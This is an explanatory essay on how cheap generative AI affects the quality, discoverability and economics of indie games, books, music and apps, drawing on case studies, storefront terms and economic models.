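# Generative AI and the Quality of Indie Creative Work

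## Indie work, open storefronts and the meanings of quality

Indie creative work means games, apps, books, music and images that individuals or small teams make and release without a large publisher. Generative AI, software that produces text, code, pictures or sound from a description, has made such work much cheaper to produce, and people disagree about how this affects its quality. Critics describe shops so full of unremarkable titles that good ones go unseen. Defenders point to people who now build games or finish novels and could never have done so before. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use "quality" to mean different things.

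Indie makers who use AI vary widely in experience. Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist who works under pseudonyms, had spent 14 years in publishing before she turned to AI, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). Naoki Fujinaga, a 45-year-old personal trainer in Japan, had played games in the style of *Diablo* for nearly thirty years but knew nothing about making one. His own game, *FireField*, is now on sale and is the subject of 虎嗅网's Chinese profile *45岁零经验健身教练借助AI三个月花费400美元开发暗黑Like游戏《FireField》* (2026).

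### How indie work reaches buyers

Most indie makers sell through open storefronts, online shops that list almost anything meeting their basic rules. While a publisher accepts only a few manuscripts, these shops leave the selection to search results, rankings, reviews and word of mouth. They had removed most of the expense of printing and the effort of finding a publisher years before people began using AI to write books.

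A developer pays only $100 to put a game on Steam, Valve's shop for PC games, and gets the money back once the game has taken $1,000, according to Valve's *Steam Direct Fee*. Valve makes its money from sales, keeping 30%, and a smaller share on games that pass $10 million, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve adds revenue share tiers for developers*. It set the fee low deliberately. In 2017 it said it was aiming for the "lowest barrier to developers as possible", PC Gamer reported, and promised to improve the algorithm that selects games to show buyers.

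Amazon charges authors nothing. A self-published ebook can be on sale around the world in 72 hours, according to Amazon's *Welcome to Kindle Direct Publishing*, and the author chooses between a 35% and a 70% royalty. At the lower rate, a 99-cent book earns its author 35 cents, according to Amazon's *eBook Royalties*. Authors can also enrol a book in Kindle+, the subscription that Amazon called Kindle Unlimited until October 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*). Subscribers pay $11.99 a month to borrow up to 20 titles at a time, and Amazon pays the author for each page they read.

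Apple's *Membership Details* lists a $99 annual fee and a 30% commission for the App Store. Developers earning up to $1 million a year can apply to pay 15%, a rate that Apple (2020) said would help the vast majority of those selling digital goods there. Musicians usually go through a distributor to get onto Spotify or Apple Music. DistroKid's *Share your music with the world* offers unlimited uploads for $24.99 a year. DistroKid takes no commission, so it earns the same from a subscriber whether or not anyone listens to their songs.

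Of Steam, Kindle, DistroKid and Apple's App Store, only Steam charges for each title. The other three charge nothing extra for another book, song or app. The lack of a per-title fee mattered less when each new book took as long to write as the first.

Open storefronts' rules on what can be sold mostly concern harm and honesty. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* bar illegal, offensive and misleading books. They also bar content that is "typically disappointing to customers". This rule comes closest to a test of merit, but a dull novel with an accurate description would probably pass.

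### What AI can do at each stage

Generative AI became better at making games during 2026. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that models had for some time been able to produce something that looked like a game, but making it fun was difficult. He credits Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with real gains in 3D modelling, music and game design. He made *Tree Appreciator*, a puzzle in which the player spots differences between two 3D trees, with a single prompt. For *Emberwick*, a fantasy village seen from above, he asked for a demonstration engine and then requested additions in ordinary language, including hills, basements joined by a tunnel, and a cave with a sleeping troll. He never looked at the code, a way of working known as vibe coding. This evidence is limited to Willison's own enjoyment of four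 small browser games that he had the model make. He thinks the new difficulty is finding a concept worth the effort.

Other makers combine several tools. Edwards (2026) reports in *Man creates playable 3D adventure game in just 24 hours using AI* that a developer called Shikhar built *Sumiro*, an adventure game with puzzles, parkour and enemies, in 24 hours. Shikhar used Claude Opus 5.5, two image generators and Tripo, which generates 3D models, along with the conventional 3D software Blender.

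Fujinaga made the game in three months for about $400. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote most of its 120,000 lines of code, and other models made its images, video and music. The game has random dungeons, 100,000 kinds of equipment, subtitles in 95 languages and voices in 70. The translation took two or three days. Little of his method was technical. He described what he wanted in everyday speech, had the model repeat the request back to him, and judged the result by playing it. As the project grew, the model began to lose track of code it had already written, so he split the code into files by job, kept an index of where each function was, and had the model tidy everything every two weeks. The game still has bugs and plain graphics, and he released it in early access, where players can try an unfinished game and report problems.

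The weak point of an app or website is whatever nobody thinks to check. Mert Eker built the football puzzle site Futbolle alone with AI help. In *Fix Stories* (Fiksdahl, 2026), Eker describes gains in speed, but also bad data and wrong code that looked finished. Players notice at once when a game character walks through a wall, but a wrong answer in a football quiz can go unnoticed for months.

AI tools cover more stages of production for books than for other indie work. Hart writes the concept, characters and outline herself, AI drafts and edits, and a human proofreader checks for errors and "AI tells". *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she divides the drafting among models, rating ChatGPT good at dialogue but "terrible at prose" and giving the "spicy scenes" to Grok. She can now draft a whole book in one sequence.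 Image models can supply the cover, and Amazon is testing its own tools to translate books and narrate them in a synthetic voice. *Kindle Unlimited is now Kindle Plus* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Kindle+ subscribers are getting more audiobooks with no human narrator.

Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) describes a music generator that makes a complete track from a single request, which can be text, a voice memo, an image or a video. It can also change one part of a track and leave the rest alone, for example by having a gospel choir sing the chorus or by replacing a single word of the lyric. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) describes new hand tools for stretching clips and shaping fades, so users who want to can spend a long time working on a song that a model wrote.

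### Generated, assisted and "slop"

An AI-generated work is one that a model made mostly from instructions, while an AI-assisted work is one that a person made using a model for some parts. The line between them is blurry, and a song that a user generated and then spent a week re-cutting by hand does not fit clearly into either category.

Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content, so it needs a firm line between them. Its test is who created the content. If a tool wrote the text, the text is AI-generated, even if the author then edited it substantially. If the author wrote it and used a tool to brainstorm, polish or check for errors, it is AI-assisted. By that test Hart's novels are AI-generated, yet the headline of Whitehead (2026) is *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels*. The test applies to each part of a book separately,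 so a novelist who wrote every word but used a model for the cover has to declare the cover. Programmers argue over a similar distinction. In *92 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, Willison insists that vibe coding is different from AI-assisted programming, though he grants some overlap.

Low-effort AI output is AI-generated work that its maker released with little selection, editing or care. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) note in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that one service promises would-be authors a formatted, "human-level book in under 30 minutes". Someone who uploads such a book without reading it has produced low-effort output.

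Critics call AI-generated work "slop", but people use the word for a method, a lack of care and a bad result as if these always went together. Members of the book site Goodreads keep public lists of slop. Reimers and Waldfogel quote the description of a related list, meant for books its contributors are "100% certain were written by A.I." That list is based on the books' origin, which the contributors are guessing. Hart insists that her novels are very high quality and offers their sales as proof. Wilkins calls her approach quantity over quality and puts the word "writer" in quotation marks. Neither supports their judgment with a close reading of a novel.

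More effort did not guarantee a better result in the games, too. *FireField* took three months of work and is still rough, while *Tree Appreciator* took one prompt and its maker found it delightful. People also produce books in high volume. Hart says she knows authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters, and she believes Amazon's algorithm favours people who can produce a new book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

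### Four things people mean by quality

Suppose a bookshop receives five new books one year and ten the next, and everyone agrees on a score out of ten for each.

| | Scores, best to worst | Average | Third-best book | Score needed to be in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Year two | 8, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The average quality of all releases has fallen from 5 to 4, but quality has held or risen at every rank: the best book is as good as before, the second-best goes from 6 to 7, and the third-best from 5 to 7. A critic who cites the average and a defender who cites the third-best book can therefore both be right about the same shop. The last column can mislead, because the top fifth covers one book in the first year and two in the second, so its threshold drops even though no position in the ranking got worse.

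The economists Reimers and Waldfogel generalize this by picturing the quality of new titles as a bell curve. If the number of titles doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the curve stays the same, the average does not change, but the new 200th-best title matches the old 100th-best, so the new 100th-best is better than the old one. If the curve shifts down and the number of titles stays the same, the average and the quality at every rank fall. If the curve shifts down while the number of titles rises, as in the invented shop, the average falls, and the 100th-best title may get better or worse depending on which change is larger.

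A third sense of quality is the quality of what a buyer actually finds, which depends on discovery, meaning the search results, rankings and recommendations that lead buyers to a title. In the invented shop, a reader who picks a book at random does worse in the second year, by a full point on average. A reader who buys the top three from a reliable ranking does better, averaging 7.3 in the second year compared with 6.3 in the first. A reader with time to look at only five books, chosen at random, would have seen the whole stock in the first year, including the 8. In the second year the best of the five averages about 7.3, because half the time the 8 is not among them.

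Economists' usual measure, consumer surplus, can miss this. It is the value buyers get beyond what they pay, and in the simplest model that Reimers and Waldfogel describe, it is proportional to log(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the appeal of each title. The exponential gives good titles nearly all the weight. A title with an appeal of 1 adds 2.7 to the sum, while one with an appeal of −5 adds less than 0.01, so it takes about 400 of the weak titles to match the strong one. But even a very bad title never lowers the total. The model assumes that buyers can see every title, so it leaves out the time they waste searching.

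The remaining sense of quality is variety. Suppose the shop's five books in the first year were a romance, a thriller, a cookery book, a sailing memoir and a volume of poems, and its ten in the second year were eight romances, a thriller and a cookery book. The shop now has twice as many titles but only three kinds of book instead of five. Romance readers may be delighted, but someone who wants a sailing memoir will find none, and neither the average nor the rankings reflect that loss.

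### What the usual measures miss

Books have no agreed quality scores, so researchers rely on evidence that buyers leave behind. Reimers and Waldfogel mainly use the number of people who have rated a book to estimate how many read it. The count is public and little affected by raters' politeness, but it measures reach rather than quality. A good novel that no one came across has no ratings, just like a terrible one that readers saw and avoided. This is a problem when the question is whether a flood of titles hides good books. Older books have also had longer to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel count each book's ratings twice, about a month apart, and use the change to put books of different ages on one scale.

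Star ratings reflect the satisfaction of people who chose a book and then rated it. Romance readers rate romances and sailors rate sailing memoirs, so 4.5 stars in one category is hard to compare with 4.5 in another. Ratings based on few reviews are even less informative. *FireField* had 27 Steam reviews, of which 20 (74%) were positive. Even if those reviewers were a random sample of all its players, the true share of satisfied players could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 87%.

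Sales ranks order books without showing how far apart they are. Some book is always ranked 100th, so ranks cannot show whether books as a whole improved from one year to the next. They also favour books with broad appeal over those written for a narrow audience. Hart aims most of her novels at small readerships. One reached Amazon's top 100, but that does not make the others worse for their intended readers.

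Revenue depends on price, advertising and the size of the back catalogue as well as on appeal. Hart reports earning more than $1 million and selling more than a million books. A million dollars would look like success for the author, but spread over 370 titles it is about $2,700 each, which would look much more ordinary for any one book. Income from Kindle+ depends on pages read, so a long book that people finish earns more than an excellent short one.

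The most popular public measure of games on Steam is concurrent players, the number of people in a game at the same moment. It favours games that people play together or for months. By this measure, a three-hour story looks abandoned within weeks, even if players loved and finished it. *Tree Appreciator* and *Sumiro* run in a web browser, so Steam doesn't count their players, and free work doesn't appear in sales ranks or revenue.

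None of these measures records whether AI was used to make the work. Reimers and Waldfogel say that ideal data would show how much each author used AI, but that no such data exist. They have to infer AI's role by comparing books released before and after language models spread, and categories that grew quickly with those that grew slowly.

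## The case that cheap generation lowers quality

Mike Rose, the indie publisher known for *Yes, Your Grace*, thought the number of games launching on Steam was crazy before generative AI and thinks it is "just impossible" now. He estimated that about a third of the demos at one Steam Next Fest, a recurring Valve showcase, had AI-generated content or promotional art, according to Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve's Steam* (2026). "So now we have that to compete with too," he said. His complaint is about competition and doesn't depend on any decline in the quality of his own games.

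People who share his view mostly worry about how cheap generation affects the market for good work. They say that good titles become harder to find, buyers lose trust, income is divided among more creators, and copyists start selling an idea before its inventor does. Each claim depends on different conditions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### Good titles become harder to find

Suppose a shop holds 1,000 titles, of which 20% are good, and makers add 2,000 more, of which only 2% are good. The number of good titles rises from 200 to 240, but their share falls from 20% to 8%. Someone who tries ten titles at random will find 0.8 good ones on average, down from two. The chance of finding none rises from 11% to 43%.

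Hardly anyone shops at random, and defenders rightly reply that rankings and reviews help buyers find good titles. Suppose a shop's ranking hides 90% of bad titles and shows every good one. Before the influx, buyers see 200 good titles and 80 bad ones, so 71% of what they see is good. Afterwards they see 240 good and 276 bad, so 47% is good. Buyers who rely on the ranking are no worse off if it keeps improving, but in this example it would have to hide about 96.5% of bad titles to get back to 71%.

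Another weakness of reviews is that somebody has to try a title first. If the number of unreviewed titles triples but the number of buyers willing to try them stays the same, each title gets on average a third as many early trials. Rankings also depend on things other than merit. If Coral Hart is right that Amazon's algorithm favours monthly releases, slow writers lose visibility however well they write.

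Obscurity predates AI, though. Techdirt traces complaints about too many games on Steam back to 2015. The GamesIndustry.biz opinion column *Discoverability is a problem that will never be solved* describes decades of work on better interfaces and learning algorithms, with no solution in sight. If most games already went unseen, many of the games now being crowded out had few buyers to lose. This seems right for games near the bottom, but less so for one that would once have been the 300th most visible of the year and earned just enough to pay for its developer's next game.

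Buyers can also get advice elsewhere. One commenter under the Techdirt article never browses Steam for new games and relies on friends and review sites instead, treating Steam as "the cashier, nothing more". That protects the buyer but doesn't help a newcomer no reviewer has heard of.

### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

The economist George Akerlof described a worse outcome in a 1970 paper on used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer does not. Suppose a good game is worth $20 to a buyer and a poor one $2, and their shop pages look alike. If half the games are good, a sensible buyer will offer at most $11, the average value. Makers of good games who need $15 a copy then leave the market. Only poor games remain, and the price falls to $2. No good games are sold, even though buyers would pay $20 for one and its maker would accept $15.

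The buyer's offer in this example is $2 plus $18 times the share of good games, so it reaches $15 only if at least 72% of games are good. In the shop above, where 20% of titles were good before the flood, the offer would have been $5.60 before it and $3.44 after. On these numbers, the shop would have failed before AI arrived if buyers couldn't judge quality. Real shops survive with many bad titles because buyers can usually tell something about a game's quality before they buy it.

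The market collapses only if buyers can't judge a title before paying or get their money back afterwards, makers have no reputation to protect, and careful makers need more than the blended price. Open storefronts weaken most of these conditions with reviews, samples, demos and refunds. GamesRadar+'s *The Steam ripoff market is so bad* links to the story of a solo developer who said that his Steam game made $1.3 million but that 99% of buyers, whatever their reasons, refunded it, leaving him $2,000.

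Unlike a used car, a finished game can be copied for almost nothing, so its maker will accept $11 a copy rather than nothing. The loss comes later, when the maker decides not to start another game.

Some sellers deliberately make quality harder to judge. In December 2024 Wren Brier, creative director of *Unpacking*, complained that copycats using the game's trademarked name were "purposely tricking Nintendo customers into buying cheap fakes", Destructoid reported. She did not say that AI was involved. According to a former employee quoted in 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever*, the Moldovan studio Midnight Works would spend a few months making a stripped-down clone of a trending game "in the hope of confusing buyers", using generative AI "at every step". Midnight Works did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

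Every new book also risks having AI-generated biographies, summaries and workbooks beside it meant to divert its sales, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Driving New Surge of Sham Books on Amazon*. The Guild, a US writers' organisation, says poor companion books had long been a problem on Amazon.

Refunds probably work worst for the cheapest titles, because few people will bother to recover $2. According to 404 Media, low-effort games sold in large numbers on Nintendo's shop because people were willing to risk that amount. Nintendo now ranks its best sellers by revenue instead of downloads.

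### The same money shared among more titles

AI-generated titles can dilute the market without deceiving anyone, even if none of them is good. The Authors Guild predicts that because of this dilution "fewer human authors will be able to sustain a living practicing their craft".

Suppose readers spend $1 million a year on 1,000 books, an average of $1,000 each. Makers then add 2,000 AI-generated books, each earning a tenth as much as an older book. If total spending stays the same, the older books now earn about $833 each, a drop of 17%. An author who needs $900 a book to keep writing would quit. Quality falls when good authors quit, and the size of the drop depends on how many were close to quitting.

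The argument is weakest in assuming that readers' total spending is fixed. If the new books bring in $200,000 of extra spending, perhaps from readers whose tastes no publisher served, the older ones lose nothing. Books that nobody buys also take no money from other books, though they still take up space in search results. So the argument holds only if AI titles sell at least a little, mostly to people who would otherwise have bought something else. Revenue per book fell in most genres between 2023 and early 2026, according to research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

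Jess Michaels has released 117 historical romances since 1999, most of them self-published. She is among the writers now finding it harder to get attention and make a living, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. The article also reports that human authors still dominate the book charts, but these cover only the top sellers, and a self-published novelist can lose a good part of her income without any change in them.

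### Copies that reach the shop first

In March 2026 the developer Freya Holmér posted a 50-second clip of a *Tetris*-like game in which the whole board rotates. Hundreds of people replied, many asking to play it. Within days someone had posted a vibe-coded version, and she eventually saw as many as four. Charlie Greenman, who made one of them, told 404 Media that it took several prompts and about a day. Holmér said the copying discourages her from sharing her work.

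Copyists have an economic advantage because inventors also pay for the ideas that fail. If a prototype costs $2,000 to build and one in ten catches on, each success has to earn back $20,000. A copyist waits for a success and pays to build only that one. Attorney Michael Wang told 404 Media that developers cannot copyright or patent an idea, although they have a much clearer case when someone copies their code or art. The maker of the horror game *The Backrooms 1998* had such a case, because the stolen version still contained his family's home videos.

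Models may also be better suited to copying than to original work. In August 2026, Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* reported that current models could really only remake existing games, and that anything original-looking took a lot of expensive prompting. Willison's results with a newer model suggest that this limit has loosened, but a finished game is still easier to describe to a model than one that nobody has designed.

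The case that alarmed developers most was *Needle In A Haystack Simulator*, in which players search about 5 million pieces of hay for one needle. Its developer's video went viral in August 2026. *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?* (zukalous, 2026) reports that GamesRadar+ had counted eight similar games on Steam by mid-September, and that one imitator released a full version before the original came out. Not all the imitations were made with AI. *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* (Grayson, 2026) describes one as a handmade copy whose developers then accused another imitator of stealing their code, possibly with AI's help.

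The fear of being copied has changed what developers do even when nobody has copied them. Alliance Arts cancelled a public demo of *Drunken Goddess Reflux*, and Digital Sun replaced a public playtest of *ReVamp* with a smaller one on its own Discord server. "Showing games early is how indies get seen," Digital Sun wrote in a post that Grayson quotes. 松本 (2026) reports in *AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求* that the developer of *Project Solaris* in Japan decided to hold back twice-weekly progress posts after developers abroad described ransom demands from people threatening to release an AI clone first. Output Lag's *Valve won't ban AI-made games* (2026) names three games in such cases, one involving $200 in Steam items. This secrecy also hurts quality, because developers lose feedback while they can still use it, and buyers lose the demo, which was one of their better protections against a bad game.

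*Steam's AI Problem* (Dean, 2026) reports that players complained in October 2026 that clones had filled Steam Next Fest. But zukalous, who writes about marketing indie games, thinks the danger to any particular game is small. He thinks a game is at risk only if its art is generic, its central idea has already gone extremely viral, and other games have explored its genre. He estimates that 99% of games don't meet these conditions, and he thinks developers who hide their games to avoid being copied will lose more than those who get copied. The 99% figure is a guess, but his reasoning is sound, because nobody clones a game they have never heard of.

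Cloning was also fast before AI. In 2014 the studio Ketchapp put its own version of the number puzzle *2048* on the App Store within days of the original becoming popular, and *2048* itself descended from a clone of *Threes!*. Millions of people enjoyed *2048*, so a copy can be good for players. Jeremy Morris, a media scholar whom 404 Media interviewed, thinks AI "just amplifies the amount that people can do". That may understate the change for Holmér, who says stealing a concept used to take skill and effort.

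Bad clones can even help the original game. The developers of the fishing game *Scale the Depths* say that shoddy mobile knockoffs became advertising for it, according to Automaton's *The developers of a viral fishing game faced countless AI slop*. One publisher's chief executive tells developers not to worry because "game feel is impossible to copy", in the words of GamesRadar+'s *Probably Stolen publisher CEO tells game devs not to stress*. Both reassurances depend on the clones being poor, so they become less convincing as the tools improve.

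### What formal models add

Economists have built parts of this case into mathematical models, which are most useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion depends on. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the cost of working by hand rises steeply with quality, while working with AI costs about 5% as much but cannot exceed 65% of the quality of human work.

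The most skilled creators keep working by hand. For others, a piece slightly better than AI's best takes far more work to make than an AI piece but sells for barely more, so they switch to AI or leave the market. The market ends up with cheap AI work, excellent human work and a gap in between. On a scale where human work rates 100, someone who would have made a 75 now publishes a 65. This is the loss critics fear, though someone who would have made a 50 may also publish a 65, which is a gain.

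Zhang and Zhang model clutter as a penalty on every purchase, equal to β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI work, η scales it, and β is how much the clutter bothers buyers. In their baseline, total welfare still rises by 261%, largely because cheap AI titles bring in new customers, raising the share of people who buy anything from 14% to 48%. Further AI work lowers welfare only when β is high, and they set β at 2.0 to produce that pattern.

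They also simulate 50 human creators. Nearly all drop out before the number recovers to 18% of the original. They tuned the settings so that some but not all creators would survive, so the 18% is closer to an input than a forecast. The results also depend on the fixed ceiling on AI quality. If AI work keeps improving, the gap moves up the scale and reaches more skilled people, while the cheap work below it gets better.

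Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, finds that generative AI can do harm even if AI work is no worse than human work. In the model, works differ only in type, and a creator who uses AI gets a random type from the range the AI tends to produce. Without intervention, most creators adopt AI, leaving some segments oversupplied and niches undersupplied.

Suppose half of all readers want romances and half want sailing memoirs, but the AI produces nine romances for every memoir. If everyone uses it, a simple version of Chaimanowong's formula (with readers and titles weighted equally) gives about 11% fewer satisfying matches than a shop whose stock mirrors readers' tastes. Each memoir then earns three times as much as each romance, which gives anyone who can write one by hand cheaply enough a reason to do so. The shortage therefore lasts only where writing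 by hand is expensive. Treating each title as a random draw is also a strong assumption, since Fujinaga, for example, did not take whatever came out when he made *FireField*.

Chaimanowong also reviews other models, whose results differ. Yuan and colleagues (2025) come closest to the critics, arguing that mass adoption of AI by low-quality creators would drive better creators off a platform unless it charged for AI use. Gao, Wang and Huang (2025) find that quality can rise while creativity and welfare fall.

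*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) reaches the more hopeful result that AI reduces demand for human work but no field of content disappears. This follows largely from the paper's assumption that AI output depends on human material, with the first pieces in any field adding the most. Pop music could survive in this sense even if only a small fraction of today's musicians earned a living from it, and the Authors Guild fears much the same future for books.

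## The case that cheap generation raises quality

In Zhang and Zhang's model, creators know how good a piece will be before they make it, but real creators and their publishers mostly don't. People who welcome the flood of cheaply made work argue that if nobody can predict which pieces will succeed, the way to get more successes is to let more people try.

### Nobody knows which work will succeed

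The economist Richard Caves considered this ignorance a basic property of the creative industries. Producers must spend all the money before they learn what buyers will pay for the finished work (Caves 2006, *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*). Hollywood's slogan for this, "nobody knows anything", comes from the screenwriter William Goldman. According to Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, roughly one in ten new films succeeds commercially, with similar figures for books and music.

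Releasing more songs adds more hits when record labels are worse at predicting which songs will succeed. Suppose musicians have 3,000 songs ready, 30 of which would become hits, but labels can afford to release only 1,000. If the labels could recognise every hit, they would release all 30, and releasing the other 2,000 songs would add none. If they picked 20 of the hits, releasing the rest would add ten. If they chose at random, they would release about ten, and releasing everything would add about 20.

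Caves thinks forecasting can help, and companies spend heavily on it because a slightly better guess is worth a lot when failure is expensive. Cheap generation lowers the cost of failure. A studio that spends two years on a game cannot afford many flops, but someone who spends three months and $400, as Fujinaga did on *FireField*, can fail and try again.

### The precedent in digital music

The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording, promoting and distributing songs had become much cheaper. Music revenue was falling over roughly the same period, and it eventually dropped 70% from its 1999 level. This weakens the argument that dilution drives makers away. Caves suggests that artists stayed partly because they enjoy the work for its own sake and accept less than they could earn elsewhere. But the number of releases doesn't show how many professionals gave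 up and how many hobbyists replaced them.

To estimate what listeners gained from the extra songs, Aguiar and Waldfogel had to infer which songs the industry would have released if costs had stayed high. They estimated each song's appeal from its market share, using 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries. They then forecast the appeal of that year's new releases in the United States from things a label could know beforehand, such as the artist's earlier sales, genre and record label. They based the forecasting rule on 2010 data to avoid hindsight, and it explained 32% of the variation in appeal.

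They then removed the two-thirds of the year's new songs with the lowest forecasts, about 90,000 songs, and calculated how much worse off listeners would have been without them. In their model, consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + D^(1−σ)). D is the sum of e^(δ/(1−σ)) over all songs, where δ is a song's appeal, and σ, which they set at about 0.75, measures how readily listeners swap one song for another. At that value, doubling a catalogue of equally good songs raises D^(1−σ) by only 19%, so songs that replace others add little to the calculated surplus.

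By this calculation, the 90,000 songs were worth $10.1 million to American listeners in 2011. Aguiar and Waldfogel then repeated the comparison as if labels had perfect foresight, deleting the two-thirds that turned out least appealing. The loss was only $0.5 million. The extra songs were therefore worth about 20 times as much as they would have been if labels could have predicted which songs would succeed. This ratio hardly changes with σ.

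The ratio depends on the quality of the forecast, and an experienced talent scout may know things that a regression leaves out. When Aguiar and Waldfogel added information to their forecast, so that it explained 43% of the variation, the ratio fell to 7.6. The gain was also small in absolute terms. Americans spent about $7 billion on recorded music in 2011, and the benefit comes to roughly $43 million, or 0.6% of that, even after adding the extra songs from earlier years of the digital era. More than 2 million older songs were still on sale, so listeners already had plenty to choose from. The study is good evidence that gatekeepers' mistakes matter, but weaker evidence that the extra songs made a great difference to listeners.

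AI also differs from cheap digital distribution, which let people release songs without changing how they wrote them. AI changes the work itself, so the extra titles may tend to be worse than the old ones.

### How far the average can fall

People argue about one of the cases that Reimers and Waldfogel describe, in which the number of titles rises while their average quality falls. Whether buyers gain in that case depends on the size of each change.

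Suppose a shop gets 1,000 new titles a year, and their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The 100th-best title marks the top 10%, which is 1.28 above the average. If the number of titles rises to 5,000 and the spread stays the same, the 100th-best marks the top 2%, which is 2.05 above the average. That title scores 1.55 if the average drops to −0.5, and 1.05 if it drops to −1. The 100th-best title is therefore better than before as long as the average drops by less than 0.77.

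| Position in the shop | 1,000 titles, average 0 | 5,000 titles, average −0.5 | 5,000 titles, average −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th-best | 2.33 | 2.38 | 1.88 |
| 100th-best | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| 500th-best | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The gains grow further down the ranking and almost vanish at the top. With an average of −0.5, the top three titles are a little worse than before, because a bell curve thins out so fast at its edge that five times as many titles can't make up for a small drop in the average. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate the same case with growth from 200,000 titles to a million, also with an average of −0.5, and describe the 200th-best title as better after the growth. On those numbers, that title should be very slightly worse, at 3.04 against 3.09. The gain starts somewhere past 700th place.

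These calculations assume that 5,000 new titles replace the original 1,000. If the original titles stay in the shop and makers add 4,000 more, quality cannot fall at any rank, however bad the additions are. For example, the hundred titles that scored at least 1.28 are still there, so the hundredth-best title must still score at least 1.28. Critics who say that the best new work is getting worse therefore have to show that good makers are giving up or doing worse work. Bad additions can also make good work harder to find, but that is a separate complaint.

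### How varied AI work is

Extra titles that do no harm at any rank may also do no good. Suppose the 4,000 extra titles have an average of −1.5 and a spread of only 0.5, so they are all similarly poor. The chance that any one of them beats 1.28 is less than one in ten million, and only about five would beat even the average earlier title. The table below keeps the same low average and changes only the spread.

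| Spread of the 4,000 added titles | Added titles scoring above 1.28 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically none |
| 1.0 | about 11 |
| 1.5 | about 127 |

With the widest spread, the added titles more than double the number of good ones, even though the typical addition is just as bad. So the case for cheap generation depends at least as much on how varied AI work is as on its average quality.

The evidence on variety is mixed. *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2023) found that when writers could get story ideas from a model, their stories became more creative individually but more alike as a group. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that asking models for more and more product ideas steadily widened the range they covered, until it approached the range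 of human ideas. But a product idea is much shorter than a novel, and varied ideas don't guarantee a wide range of quality in the finished work.

Reimers and Waldfogel report that a company selling an AI book generator rates AI as well suited to romance and thrillers but poorly suited to poetry and literary fiction. The company has an incentive to exaggerate what AI can do, so its account of AI's weaknesses is credible. If it is right, the extra attempts will be concentrated in a few genres and do little for the others. Publishing more titles also doesn't seem to help much by itself. One author in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, whose output suggests heavy use of AI, had 456 titles with a total of 37 ratings.

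Makers can also improve their chances before release by generating ten drafts and publishing only the best, which will on average be 1.54 spreads better than a typical draft. With an average of −1.5 and a spread of 1, this brings the published title up to about 0, level with the old average. With a spread of 0.5, it reaches only −0.73. This is better for buyers than selection after release, because the nine rejected drafts never reach the shop. But it only works if the maker can tell which draft is best, and the argument began with the claim that nobody can. Makers are presumably better at spotting a broken draft than a future hit, so selection would be more useful for keeping out the worst work than for finding bestsellers.

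### People who could not have finished before

Cheap tools also change who can try to make creative work. A person with an idea for a game used to need programming skills, or the money to hire a programmer, and usually an artist and a composer as well. Selling the game abroad meant paying translators. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that AI might let unskilled people make works that are of uncertain quality but better than anything they could have made without it.

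That is good for the people concerned, but the benefit to buyers is less clear. A mediocre game from someone who previously made nothing adds nothing near the top of the ranking. The best reason to expect buyers to benefit comes from Caves, who describes artistic careers as a long series of elimination rounds run by teachers, agents and publishers. He says that passing an early round is a very poor predictor of success in later ones. If so, the people who dropped out early, or never entered because they lacked money, probably include some who would have been very good. AI gives them another route to an audience.

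Fujinaga is the clearest example of AI widening access to game development. He used models in place of the programmers, artists, composer and translators he could not have paid, so his own English hardly mattered. He decided what the game should be and played it until he was satisfied. Of its 27 reviews, 20 are positive, which is respectable for a beginner's unfinished game, but the audience is very small.

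Hart's work was better received, with one of her AI-drafted novels reaching Amazon's top 100. But she was already an experienced novelist, so the old system had hardly shut her out. Her case shows what AI can do for a professional who already knows what romance readers want.

Tim Boucher has written hundreds of books using AI and reports earning thousands of dollars from them, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. That is probably tens of dollars a book. Some people paid for the books, but sales don't measure how much buyers enjoyed them.

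These three are also unusual because journalists and researchers noticed them. Creators whose work finds no audience rarely get profiled. The three cases show that a well-received AI-assisted work is possible, but not how often one appears, and the case for more attempts depends on that rate.

### Whether buyers can find the best of it

Even if some of the new work is very good, buyers have to find it. In the shop with the widest spread of added titles, 227 of the 5,000 titles score above 1.28, compared with 100 of 1,000 before. The number of good titles has more than doubled, which would please a buyer with a perfect ranking, but a buyer who picks at random now needs about 22 tries to find one, up from ten.

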